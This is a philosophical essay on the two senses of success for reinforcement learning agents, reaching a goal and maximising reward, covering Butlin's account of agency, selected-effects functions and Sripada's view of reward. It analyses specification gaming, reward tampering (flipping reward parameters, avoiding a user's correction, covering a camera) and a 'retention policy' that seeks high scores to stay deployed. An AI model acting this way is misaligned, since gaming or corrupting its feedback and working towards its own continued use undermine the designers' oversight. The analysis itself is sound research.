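# What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to succeed: reaching a goal and maximising reward

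## Reward, goals and two senses of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions in ordinary language. People say that the system succeeds at its task when training goes well and fails when it goes badly, but success can mean two things. A robot that collects rubbish may succeed by getting the rubbish into the bin, or by getting as high a reward as possible. Usually it does both, since the engineers chose the reward to track the job. It can do one without the other when the reward measures the job badly, or when conditions change after training.

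### The formal setting

The standard description has an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent that it can influence but not change at will. At each time step, the agent receives information about the state of the environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a single number, which may be positive, negative or zero. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process if the probability of each possible next state and reward depends only on the current state and action.

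A run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's performance over an episode is its return, the sum of the rewards with later ones usually discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

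A policy is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. An action can matter because of what it leads to, so the reward in a state is distinct from the state's value, which is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because the coffee can't be made without it.

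Much of the disagreement about success comes from confusing the learning algorithm with the policy. During training, the algorithm takes in states, actions and rewards, and adjusts the policy so that returns tend to rise. The policy is the product of training. Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that engineers sometimes stop training once a system performs well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. Nobody needs to compute a reward after that, so the rubbish robot can go on collecting rubbish in a building where no scoring program is running.

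"It maximises reward" may mean that engineers designed the algorithm to raise returns, or that the trained agent is pursuing reward. Whether the agent pursues reward is an open question, and Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the algorithm's design does not settle it. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those need not have been about reward. Some definitions assume an answer. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. Their results therefore concern ideal maximisers, and applying them to a trained network requires a further argument.

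### Task, reward function and signal

The intended task, the reward function and the reward signal can differ from one another. The intended task is what the designers want done. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the designers either write it by hand or have a program learn it from human judgments. The reward signal is the number that the learning algorithm receives. Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. That communication can fail if the reward function misstates the intended task, or if the signal is corrupted before it reaches the algorithm.

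*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states to show how much damage bad wording can do. In the first state the agent receives no reward, and it typically stays there a long time before it gets out. The second state leads to the third and gives a reward of −1 for every step the agent spends there. The third gives a large reward, M, after which the agent returns to the first. The best policy keeps repeating this cycle.

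Now suppose that the reward function also gives a reward of M/20 for standing on the stepping stone, on the reasonable grounds that being there is progress. If M is large and the wait in the first state is long enough, a policy that reaches the stepping stone and stays there gets the highest average reward. By the designer's own measure, that policy averages −1 per step, the worst possible average. Even a careful designer can end up with this mistake. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning reward functions from people's choices can produce it, because people choose things partly for what they lead to, while the method treats every choice as evidence of what they want for its own sake.

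The second gap occurs when the rule for assigning reward is right but the agent receives the wrong number. A dirty camera lens, a software fault or the agent's own actions can cause this. Everitt and colleagues use one symbol for the reward function the designers intended and another for the one running on the computer, which produces the reward the agent observes.

### Two standards of success

A standard of success is a measure of how good a piece of behaviour is, together with whoever or whatever sets that measure. Behaviour is an *instrumental success* if it helps reach some goal, regardless of the signal that scores it, and a *non-instrumental success* if it maximises the reward signal itself. Neither label is an established term. Under the faulty reward function, the policy that stays on the stepping stone is a complete non-instrumental success, but relative to the designer's goal it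 is as bad an instrumental failure as the example allows.

The non-instrumental standard is not unusual. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception and language, serve the maximisation of reward. On this view, success is measured by reward, and seeing or speaking well is a means of getting more of it.

The closest existing distinction is in the essay *Two notions of a goal*. It separates target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim to achieve, from success metrics, the magnitude an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For an animal, a target state might be eating an ice cream, and the success metric the value conveyed by the resulting reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the target states are whatever the trained policy steers the agent towards, and the success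 metric is the number the reward function outputs. This distinction is a close but imperfect match for the two standards of success, because the essay classifies the goals at work in an agent's learning and acting, whereas "instrumental success" is a judgement about behaviour, and the goal used to judge it may be somebody else's.

A claim of instrumental success is therefore incomplete unless we specify the goal and whose goal it is. The designers of the rubbish robot want a clean floor. If the robot has come to pursue something else, such as full bins, tipping clean paper into a bin serves the robot's goal without making the floor any cleaner.

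### A corridor with a coin

A toy case shows how the standards come apart and how hard it can be to notice. A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A coin lies in cell 5. Arriving at the coin gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end of the corridor. The discount rate is 0.9, and the designers want the agent to fetch the coin. An agent that walks right gets 0 for the step into cell 4 and 1 for the step into cell 5, so its return is

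G₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

No policy achieves a higher return. An agent that steps left once before turning round reaches the coin on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729.

Four different policies earn the full 0.9. The coin policy goes wherever the coin is. The rightward policy always goes right. The signal policy goes wherever the agent expects the reward signal. The retention policy does the same, but only because the designers keep high-scoring policies in use, and staying in use serves some other purpose that the agent can achieve only later, outside the corridor. Words such as "expects" and "purpose" are shorthand here for patterns of behaviour across situations. What would justify using them literally is a separate question.

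The trained agent makes decisions only in cells 3 and 4, where all four policies output "go right". Nobody could therefore tell the policies apart by watching the agent in this corridor.

The designers can change the corridor in two ways. In the first, they move the coin to cell 1, and reaching it still gives a reward of 1. In the second, the coin stays in cell 5 but no longer gives a reward, and a switch in cell 1 delivers a signal of 1 when the agent steps on it. Suppose that training has stopped, the agent can see the coin and the switch, and any beliefs it has about what produces the signal are true.

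| Policy | Original corridor | Coin moved to cell 1 | Switch at cell 1 gives the signal, coin at 5 gives none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Right; gets coin; return 0.9 | Left; gets coin; return 0.9 | Right; gets coin; return 0 |
| Rightward | Right; gets coin; return 0.9 | Right; no coin; return 0 | Right; gets coin; return 0 |
| Signal | Right; gets coin; return 0.9 | Left; gets coin; return 0.9 | Left; no coin; return 0.9 |
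| Retention | Right; gets coin; return 0.9 | Left; gets coin; return 0.9 | Left; no coin; return 0.9 |

Moving the coin exposes only the rightward policy, under which the agent walks to an empty cell and fails by both standards. The switch test divides the policies differently. Under the coin and rightward policies, the agent fetches the coin but scores nothing, which is an instrumental success by the designers' standard and a non-instrumental failure. Under the signal and retention policies, both results are reversed. An experimenter needs both tests to identify the coin policy, because the rightward policy also reaches the coin in the switch test, by luck.

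The switch test is a small version of the test Turner uses to define a "reward optimizer", which is an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, because the definition depends only on the agent's choices.

Neither test separates the signal policy from the retention policy. To separate them, the designers would have to break the link between the score and continued use, for instance by telling the agent that this run is its last whatever the result. An agent with the signal policy would still go to the switch, but one with the retention policy would no longer have a reason to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes something similar to the retention policy, a system that wants to be deployed regardless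 of reward. Such a system may want deployment as an end, whereas an agent with the retention policy seeks both the signal and continued use as steps towards something further.

The assumption that the agent's beliefs are true also matters. If nothing in its experience links the switch to the signal, an agent following the signal policy goes right, to a coin that no longer gives reward, and behaves exactly like an agent following the coin policy. An experimenter who wants to identify the signal policy must therefore know or control what the agent believes about the scoring. This explains why the definition that OpenAI adopts for language models refers to beliefs. It defines reward-seeking as the causal sensitivity of behaviour to beliefs about what the grader prefers, where the grader is the person or program that scores a model's output. Reward-seeking is terminal when reward is the end,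 as in the signal policy, and instrumental when reward is a means to something else, as in the retention policy.

Language models raise the same difficulty as the corridor. According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), as long as the grader rewards what the designers wanted, a model that is after the grader's approval acts just like one that is after the designers' objective. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that this difference in motive matters because near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

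### Three uses of "instrumental"

The word "instrumental" refers to three different relations in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. In "instrumental success", behaviour is the means and a goal is the end. For example, walking to the right is good because it gets the coin.

For Butlin, a system behaves instrumentally when it produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over an episode, for example by making later rewards available. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 brings no reward itself but is instrumental in this sense. Butlin bases an account of agency on this idea. Everitt and colleagues use "instrumental goal" in a related sense, in which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward.

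In the remaining use, reward itself is the means. The retention policy is the example, and "instrumental reward-seeking" is the usual kind of phrase.

The same behaviour can be instrumental in one of these senses but not in another. Under the signal policy in the switch test, the agent's first step, from cell 3 to cell 2, is instrumental in Butlin's sense because the reward comes one step later. The walk as a whole is a non-instrumental success, because its only merit is that it obtains the signal. The pursuit of the signal is terminal, since the agent doesn't pursue it for the sake of anything else. Butlin's claim that reinforcement learning agents are capable of instrumental behaviour therefore doesn't imply that they must care about something other than reward.

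### Gaming and tampering

An agent can earn a high return without doing the intended task through specification gaming or reward tampering. In specification gaming, the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function by finding an unintended solution that scores well. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that produces the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, with a definition of tampering that covers inappropriate influence on the reward process but excludes gaming the reward function.

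The corridor allows gaming if the designers forget to end the episode at cell 5 and leave the coin lying there. The rule "give 1 on arrival at the coin" then applies to every arrival. An agent that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 collects a reward on every second step, and its return is

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74,

more than five times what it would get for fetching the coin once. Nothing has broken. The program is applying the rule as written, and the designers wrote the wrong rule.

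Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the reward the agent earns at each step for each diamond and each rock in the area. They start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. If the agent visits a tile that stands for the user, the user corrects both parameters. But each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on that tile flips the parameter's value. A policy that maximises the observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects all the rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended reward function, which subtracts rocks from diamonds, would give 0.

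An agent can also tamper with the reward function without changing its parameters. Walking round the user to avoid the correction counts as tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent to pass the user and receive it. On this definition, an agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by breaking one of the conditions under which the designers expected the function to match their intentions. In a second kind of tampering, the agent leaves the function alone but corrupts the information the function receives about the environment. For example, the rubbish robot could cover its camera so that the scoring program registers a clean floor.

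A list of states, actions and rewards does not show whether an agent is gaming its reward rule or tampering with its reward. Everitt and colleagues concede this about their own grid, where the parameter tiles count as a reward function only under a particular interpretation of the environment. The switch in the corridor is also ambiguous, because the agent takes the same two steps and receives the same 0.9 in either case. If the designers mistakenly wrote a rule that gives 1 for arriving at cell 1, an agent that goes there is gaming the rule. If stepping on the switch sends a pulse down the wire that carries the reward, so that the number no longer depends on the rule, the agent is tampering.

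Neither label implies a particular motive. An agent may move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 because it is pursuing the reward signal, or because training has strengthened a habit of stepping onto coins. The return is 4.74 in both cases. An agent can also tamper by accident, if its usual route to the coin crosses the tile that resets the score.

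## How a history of learning can set a standard of success

Both standards of success, reaching a goal and maximising reward, assume that a trained agent can succeed or fail at all. A heart that stops pumping has failed, whereas a glacier that melts before it reaches the sea has not failed at anything. Butlin calls the heart's activity "norm-governed", meaning that a non-arbitrary standard makes its performance correct or incorrect, or better or worse. But a heart is not an agent, so an account of agency has to explain both where such standards come from and what an agent has that a heart lacks. Butlin looks for both answers in history, using an idea from the philosophy of biology.

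### Functions from selection and learning

According to the selected-effects theory of function, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. Those hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. The theory also allows for malfunction. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* is a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function because ancestral glands were selected for doing so. This standard is descriptive and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

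In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse gave the counterexample of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, so Wright's definition implies that the leak's function is to poison people, which is wrong. Many later versions of the theory therefore require a process of selection.

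Whether learning can give functions to what it produces matters for trained agents. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that the products of an evolved mechanism can inherit functions from it. When an octopus changes its skin to match a patch of seabed, the new pattern has the function of hiding the octopus there, even if no octopus has ever had that pattern before. What an animal learns can get a function from its learning mechanism in the same way.

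Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that feedback can also create functions directly. Suppose a child claps, a parent smiles, and the child learns to clap at suitable moments. The clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution favoured. Shea treats learning from feedback like natural selection because both build complex abilities, which the leaking hose lacks. These abilities bring about an outcome robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances.

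Butlin extends this reasoning to machine learning. Natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population, while learning preserves or changes features of a single system, such as the weights of a neural network. In both cases, feedback on a feature's effects determines whether the feature lasts.

Different sources of function can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. For Shea, learning gives the lever-pressing a function, although it does nothing to keep the rat alive and is an evolutionary disadvantage. Shea also recognises functions from deliberate design. Engineers could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. Finding the power source would be its function by design, even though no feedback would have sustained the behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent has both a designer and a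 history of feedback, so its behaviour can have conflicting functions too.

### What an agent has that a heart lacks

Butlin starts from the work of Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. For Dretske, an output of type B is an action if it comes about in a way that meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
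2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores, and its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever that state occurs. It learns this because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action.

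The learning requirement excludes simpler systems. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant, change colour at the height of summer. On Dretske's account, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts, because neither learned its response. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why evolution or design could not establish the same connection as learning. Butlin accepts the requirement but makes the opposite complaint, that Dretske's three conditions are too permissive.

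The counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In training, it receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserves this causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet thus meets all three conditions, but like the heart, it only performs a function and doesn't pursue anything.

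Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a reinforcement learning system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the screen as input and the game score as reward. AlexNet's feedback specifies the right answer, whereas DQN's feedback is only the change in score, which does not show what the best move would have been. Each of DQN's moves also changes the next screen, while AlexNet's output has no effect on which picture comes next. To score well, DQN may have to make a move that gains no points but leads to a position where points are available. Its learning algorithm, Q-learning, can make such a move more likely because it passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it.

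This difference is the basis of Butlin's "instrumental view" of agency. On this view, a system is an agent if and only if at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and must have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes.

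Functions belong to features of a system, while goals belong to the whole system. Training gives functions to features of AlexNet, such as its panda pattern, which lasted because it led to correct labels. Features of DQN have functions too, but DQN also makes a sequence of moves over an episode, and we can explain a move by its contribution to greater reward over that episode. When we explain a move this way, we attribute a goal to DQN as a whole. In Butlin's sense, a system with a goal is one whose outputs we can judge by how well they serve that goal. Butlin does not mean a goal that a person has in mind, and is not drawing the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

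### Harder cases

The instrumental view gives definite answers for several systems that look borderline.

| System | Does learning shape its outputs? | Is the process sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit solver | Yes | No | No |
| Planner with a ready-made model | No | Yes | No |
| Policy frozen after training | Yes, in the past | Yes, in the past | Yes |
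| Supervised copy of an agent | Yes | No | No |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Yes | No | No |

A multi-armed bandit problem resembles a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The system has to learn which machine pays best, but playing one doesn't change the situation it faces next, so it can't influence its later inputs. A planner can calculate a long chain of consequences, but it also fails, because the programmer supplied its model of the environment and it has learned nothing.

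Butlin defines agents by their actions, and actions by what caused them. A policy that is frozen but still in use after training, like the rubbish robot's, remains an agent because it still produces its outputs as a result of that training. If agency were a capacity to learn, the policy would stop being an agent when training ended, while an untrained network giving random outputs would already be one. Butlin's definition also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

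Butlin's conclusion about the supervised copy is harder to accept. If engineers record what a trained agent does in every state and train a second network to give the same outputs, the two networks will behave identically, but according to Butlin only the original is an agent. The recorded outputs are what they are because of their instrumental value, but the process that trained the copy was not sensitive to that value. An observer could not tell from the networks' behaviour which one was the agent, and would need to know how each was trained.

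A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent either. During training, its guess at the next word doesn't affect the text it sees next, so it cannot learn to exploit such effects. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on that input. Some translation systems use beam search, a method that compares several candidate sentences before choosing one. This doesn't make them agents, because the system's output is then a whole sentence, and beam search doesn't select sentences for their effect on later inputs.

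Butlin cites InstructGPT as an example of a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether such a model is an agent. The answer seems to depend on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, every word changes the input for the next and the reward depends on the whole answer, so the model meets both conditions. If the whole answer is a single output and the next prompt does not depend on it, the training looks more like a bandit problem. There is no such doubt when a model trains on tasks with many steps, such as running a program, reading the result and trying again, because each action affects what the model sees next.

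### What did the history select?

Butlin takes an agent's outputs to promote greater reward, but the history of training also fits other descriptions. Whenever the agent walked right to the end of the corridor, it reached the coin, which triggered the reward signal. Both results help explain why training strengthened the habit of walking right. The choice between them matters only once the coin stops triggering the signal. Walking to the coin then still counts as success if training set the standard of reaching the coin, but not if it set the standard of triggering the signal.

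Philosophers of mind have long argued about a similar problem with frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and in the wild this usually catches a fly. Its visual state might represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. If the frog snaps at a plastic pellet, it has made a mistake if the state represents a fly or food, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which of these the state represents, because if the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at such things was just as adaptive as snapping at flies.

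The standard reply is that selection is a causal process. Pumping and thumping always went together in ancestral hearts, but only pumping caused hearts to survive. This reply helps when one of the two candidates is only a side effect, as a lamp in the corridor would be if it flashed at every coin but had no influence on training. But the coin and the signal were both part of the causal route, since reaching the coin caused the signal and the signal caused the change in the policy.

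Karen Neander's example of an antelope has the same structure. A gene alters the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and grows healthier. Every step helped to preserve the gene, so we cannot tell which step is its function just by asking what caused it to be preserved.

The main theories choose between the steps differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For Millikan, the frog's state represents food, because snapping contributed to its own selection only when food was there to feed ancestral frogs. For Neander, what the state represents depends on what the system could respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured sensitivity to it, and on her account the state represents something small, dark and moving.

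Millikan's and Neander's theories concern what inner states represent, so applying them to an agent's goals is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, they give different answers. Training reinforced walking right only when the reward signal arrived, so Millikan's test favours the signal. But the corridor agent can see the coin, while the reward goes to the learning algorithm and need not be an input to the policy. Neander's test therefore favours the coin, or whatever visible feature the policy responds to.

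Paul Pietroski illustrates the conflict with imaginary creatures called kimu. Kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb hills to see it. This keeps them away from their predators, the snorf, who hunt in the valleys, and selection preserved the kimu's ability to detect red for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red produces in a kimu means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if there were a red flag among them. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red, while Millikan accepts her theory's surprising result. An agent that walks to a coin that no longer gives reward is much like a kimu walking towards the flag.

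Shea asks which description best explains why a behaviour lasted. In the frog's case, this rules out "something that promotes fitness", because that only restates that the frog survived and reproduced. If reward plays the part in learning that fitness plays in evolution, the same reasoning counts against using the reward signal as the standard of success. Training kept every reinforced behaviour because of its reward, so fetching the coin better explains why it kept this one. Similarly, Shea says that the function of a rat's learned swimming in a water maze is to reach the submerged platform, and that the unpleasantness of not reaching it is the feedback that explains why the behaviour stabilised.

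The parallel with fitness is imperfect, however. A reward signal is a particular event that can occur without the coin, and the signal drives learning. If coins stop producing reward during training and the agent discovers a switch that does, the algorithm will strengthen whatever leads to the switch. Butlin can also point out that the algorithm's rules make greater reward more likely in most environments, while coins matter only in this one. These are strong reasons to say that the learning algorithm has the function of promoting reward, but weaker reasons to say the same of a frozen policy, which the algorithm no longer corrects.

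More varied training would remove some of the uncertainty about which effect was selected. Shea makes this point about the brain's system for comparing quantities, which represents the number of objects rather than their total area because number explains the system's usefulness across many different situations. Placing coins all over the corridor would likewise rule out "go right" as the selected effect. But as long as every coin gives reward and nothing else does, more variety cannot settle whether the selected effect is reaching the coin or receiving the reward signal.

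Some philosophers accept that the question has no exact answer. Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless, and David Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Shea rules out "little black thing" as the content of the frog's state but leaves that content indeterminate between a fly and a flying nutritious object. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts fail to solve the problem and offers a new account based on explanation.

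Butlin's distinction between functions and goals suggests a way to keep both answers. The learned habit could have the function of reaching the coin, while the whole agent has the goal of greater reward. When the agent reaches a coin that gives no reward, the habit would perform its function but the agent would miss its goal. This view is coherent, but it still needs an argument that the goal belongs to the trained agent as well as to its training process.

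### An agent without a history

If standards of success depend on history, something without a history has no standard of success. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that comes into existence by chance. Swampman's heart has no function on the selected-effects theory. His thoughts are about nothing on theories that derive mental content from functions, although Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Many people find this hard to believe. A machine learning version would be a network whose random starting weights happened to be exactly those of a trained agent. It would behave just like the trained agent, but it would not be an agent on Butlin's account. Butlin accepts that a newly formed swampman would not be one either.

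Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases cannot overturn a theory of what function or representation really is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even though it might be natural to call it that. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembled a replica of his old car, identical except that its "fuel gauge" did not respond to the amount of fuel in the tank. The gauge would not be broken, because nothing had given it the function of measuring fuel, though we might want to say that it was.

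Shea makes the result easier to accept by allowing functions to arise quickly. Suppose two monkeys appear by chance, and one reaches accurately for grapes while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, neither is doing anything wrong. After a while, accurate reaching has fed the first monkey and feedback has reinforced the behaviour, which sets a standard by which a later miss would be a failure. A network formed by chance could likewise acquire functions if it went on learning, but it would never get any from learning if its weights were fixed.

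In *From reinforcement learning to agency*, Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023) judge a system by its present goal-directed behaviour, regardless of its origins. They estimate its agency by which models best let an observer predict and control it. On this view organs and cells are goal-seeking agents, so the heart would count as well. One of their examples is a flatworm whose head degenerates in water containing barium. Within a week or two, it grows a new head that tolerates barium. Flatworms do not meet barium in the wild, so selection cannot have favoured that particular response. A defender of selected effects can answer that selection favoured a general ability to regrow working parts, much as it favoured the octopus's ability to match unfamiliar seabeds.

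Butlin argues against relying only on present reasoning because AlexNet and DQN reason equally little when they choose an output. They differ in why they produce their outputs, and that difference lies in their training. This argument is weaker against Seifert and colleagues, who look for flexible behaviour rather than reasoning. But their estimates of agency depend on the observer, whereas Butlin wanted history to provide a standard that is the same for every observer.

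### Criteria from outside

Another objection is that, although a trained agent can meet or miss a standard, the standard is not the agent's own. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) develop this objection in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. It comes from within the field, as Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In enactive theories, perception and thought are part of a living body's engagement with its surroundings. An organism has to keep itself alive, so what happens to it can be good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.

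Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether it sets the criteria itself. They argue that supervised learning systems do neither, because people provide the labels that define a correct answer. Classical planners check whether they have met conditions fixed in advance. A control system can measure at every moment how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning goes further, since the agent evaluates behaviour by what it led to over time, but the criteria still come from outside the agent, through the reward function. Some researchers have built agents that generate their own rewards, for example for getting better at predicting their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as progress, but not full autonomy.

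Organisms do differ from reinforcement learning agents. *E. coli* bacteria change direction when they detect a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals, and a bacterium that failed to do so might die. A low return need not threaten a game-playing program in a comparable way. Shea recognises part of this difference by holding that only organisms can have functions based on their own survival. But Shea also allows feedback to create functions, and Butlin asks only that a standard be non-arbitrary. A heart did not set its own standard either. The objection therefore does not refute Butlin's minimal notion of success, but it does give a reason not to assume that success by that standard is good for the agent or matters to it.

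### Acting for reasons

Some agents in the 2022 paper look ahead when they choose an action, and others do not. One of Butlin's examples, R-Max, keeps one table of the states each action is likely to lead to and another of the expected reward in each state. It calculates several steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Another method, Monte Carlo control, averages the total reward that followed each action in past episodes and never represents where an action leads. Systems of both types are agents because the process that produces their outputs is sensitive to instrumental value.

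Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment are also capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". With a system such as R-Max, we can examine the calculation behind a choice as well as the training history. The calculation compares amounts of predicted reward, which is some evidence about the standard the system is using now. The prediction may still be wrong. If the coin no longer gives a reward but R-Max's table has not changed, R-Max will go to the coin because it predicts a reward there.

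## Whether reward defines success or is evidence of it

R-Max uses reward both to correct its tables and to choose where to go. One number can serve both purposes in a program because a programmer supplies it. It is harder to find anything in a person or an animal that could serve both, and philosophers who have tried disagree about how reward relates to success. At UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that reward signals are only evidence of what an agent is trying to get. The next day, Chandra Sripada argued that the reward function determines what counts as success, and that an agent cannot acquire a different standard through learning.

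### Two jobs for one number

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls the difficulty "the puzzle of reward". The signal that updates the learner should be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, like the response to a sweet taste. But what the learner is trying to get should be what ultimately matters to it, and in people that seems to include much more than sweet tastes.

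Temporal-difference learning, a standard family of learning rules, shows how one number can do both jobs. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of the reward still to come from each state, and corrects it after every step. Without discounting, the correction is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

where s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The agent adds δ to V(s), or in practice a fraction of δ. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. If all its estimates start at 0, δ is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse expected the cheese and has nothing to learn. Reward is the teacher here. It is also the target, because V estimates future reward and the mouse chooses by V.

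Brains may do something similar. Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in 1997 that dopamine activity encodes δ. Montague and Berns argue in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation* that an animal choosing between things with no natural basis for comparison must first convert them to a common scale. Other researchers think that people and animals make many choices by rules of thumb, without representing value as a quantity. If so, the puzzle is less pressing for living things, but it would still arise for artificial agents, because engineers build such a quantity into them.

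### Reward as a fixed criterion

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which actions lead to cheese, but it cannot "knowingly and competently" choose grapes over cheese. By "knowingly", Sripada means with a value function that accurately predicts future reward, and by "competently", without mistakes.

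On these definitions the claim is close to a tautology, because an agent that predicts reward correctly and always picks the action with the highest predicted reward will go for the cheese. Sripada's more substantial claim is that the agent cannot learn to prefer grapes, because learning requires a criterion and the reward function is that criterion. Every machine learning system has an objective function, which measures how well the system is doing, and parameters, which training adjusts to improve that measurement. Training can do this only because the objective function stays fixed.

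A program that learns a reward function from people's judgments still has a fixed criterion, its own objective, such as agreement with those judgments. Sripada makes the same reply to the suggestion that an agent could choose among several reward functions. The agent would need a higher-order reward function to choose by, and somebody would have to specify that one in advance. Making the agent's world larger doesn't remove the fixed criterion either, and adding randomness to its choices only makes it less predictable.

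A more promising idea is to give the agent an abstract target, "do whatever morality requires", and the ability to reason about what that is. Such an agent might begin by deceiving others for its own benefit, ask whether everyone could act that way, and stop. But an agent with the target "do whatever your selfish interests require" could reach the same principle by the same reasoning, and Sripada argues that the principle would not motivate it.

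Sripada rejects an analogy between reward functions and priors in Bayesian reasoning. People who start with different priors, or degrees of belief, tend to converge as evidence accumulates, provided none of them began by ruling out the truth. The analogy suggests that agents with different reward functions might likewise converge on the right aims. But degrees of belief change with learning, so Sripada compares them to the agent's values and policy. Sripada compares the reward function to the rule for scoring beliefs by their accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

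Sripada concludes that a reinforcement learning agent with a bad reward function is not truly morally responsible for the bad things it does. The argument makes reward the agent's own standard of success. This is close to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", as quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

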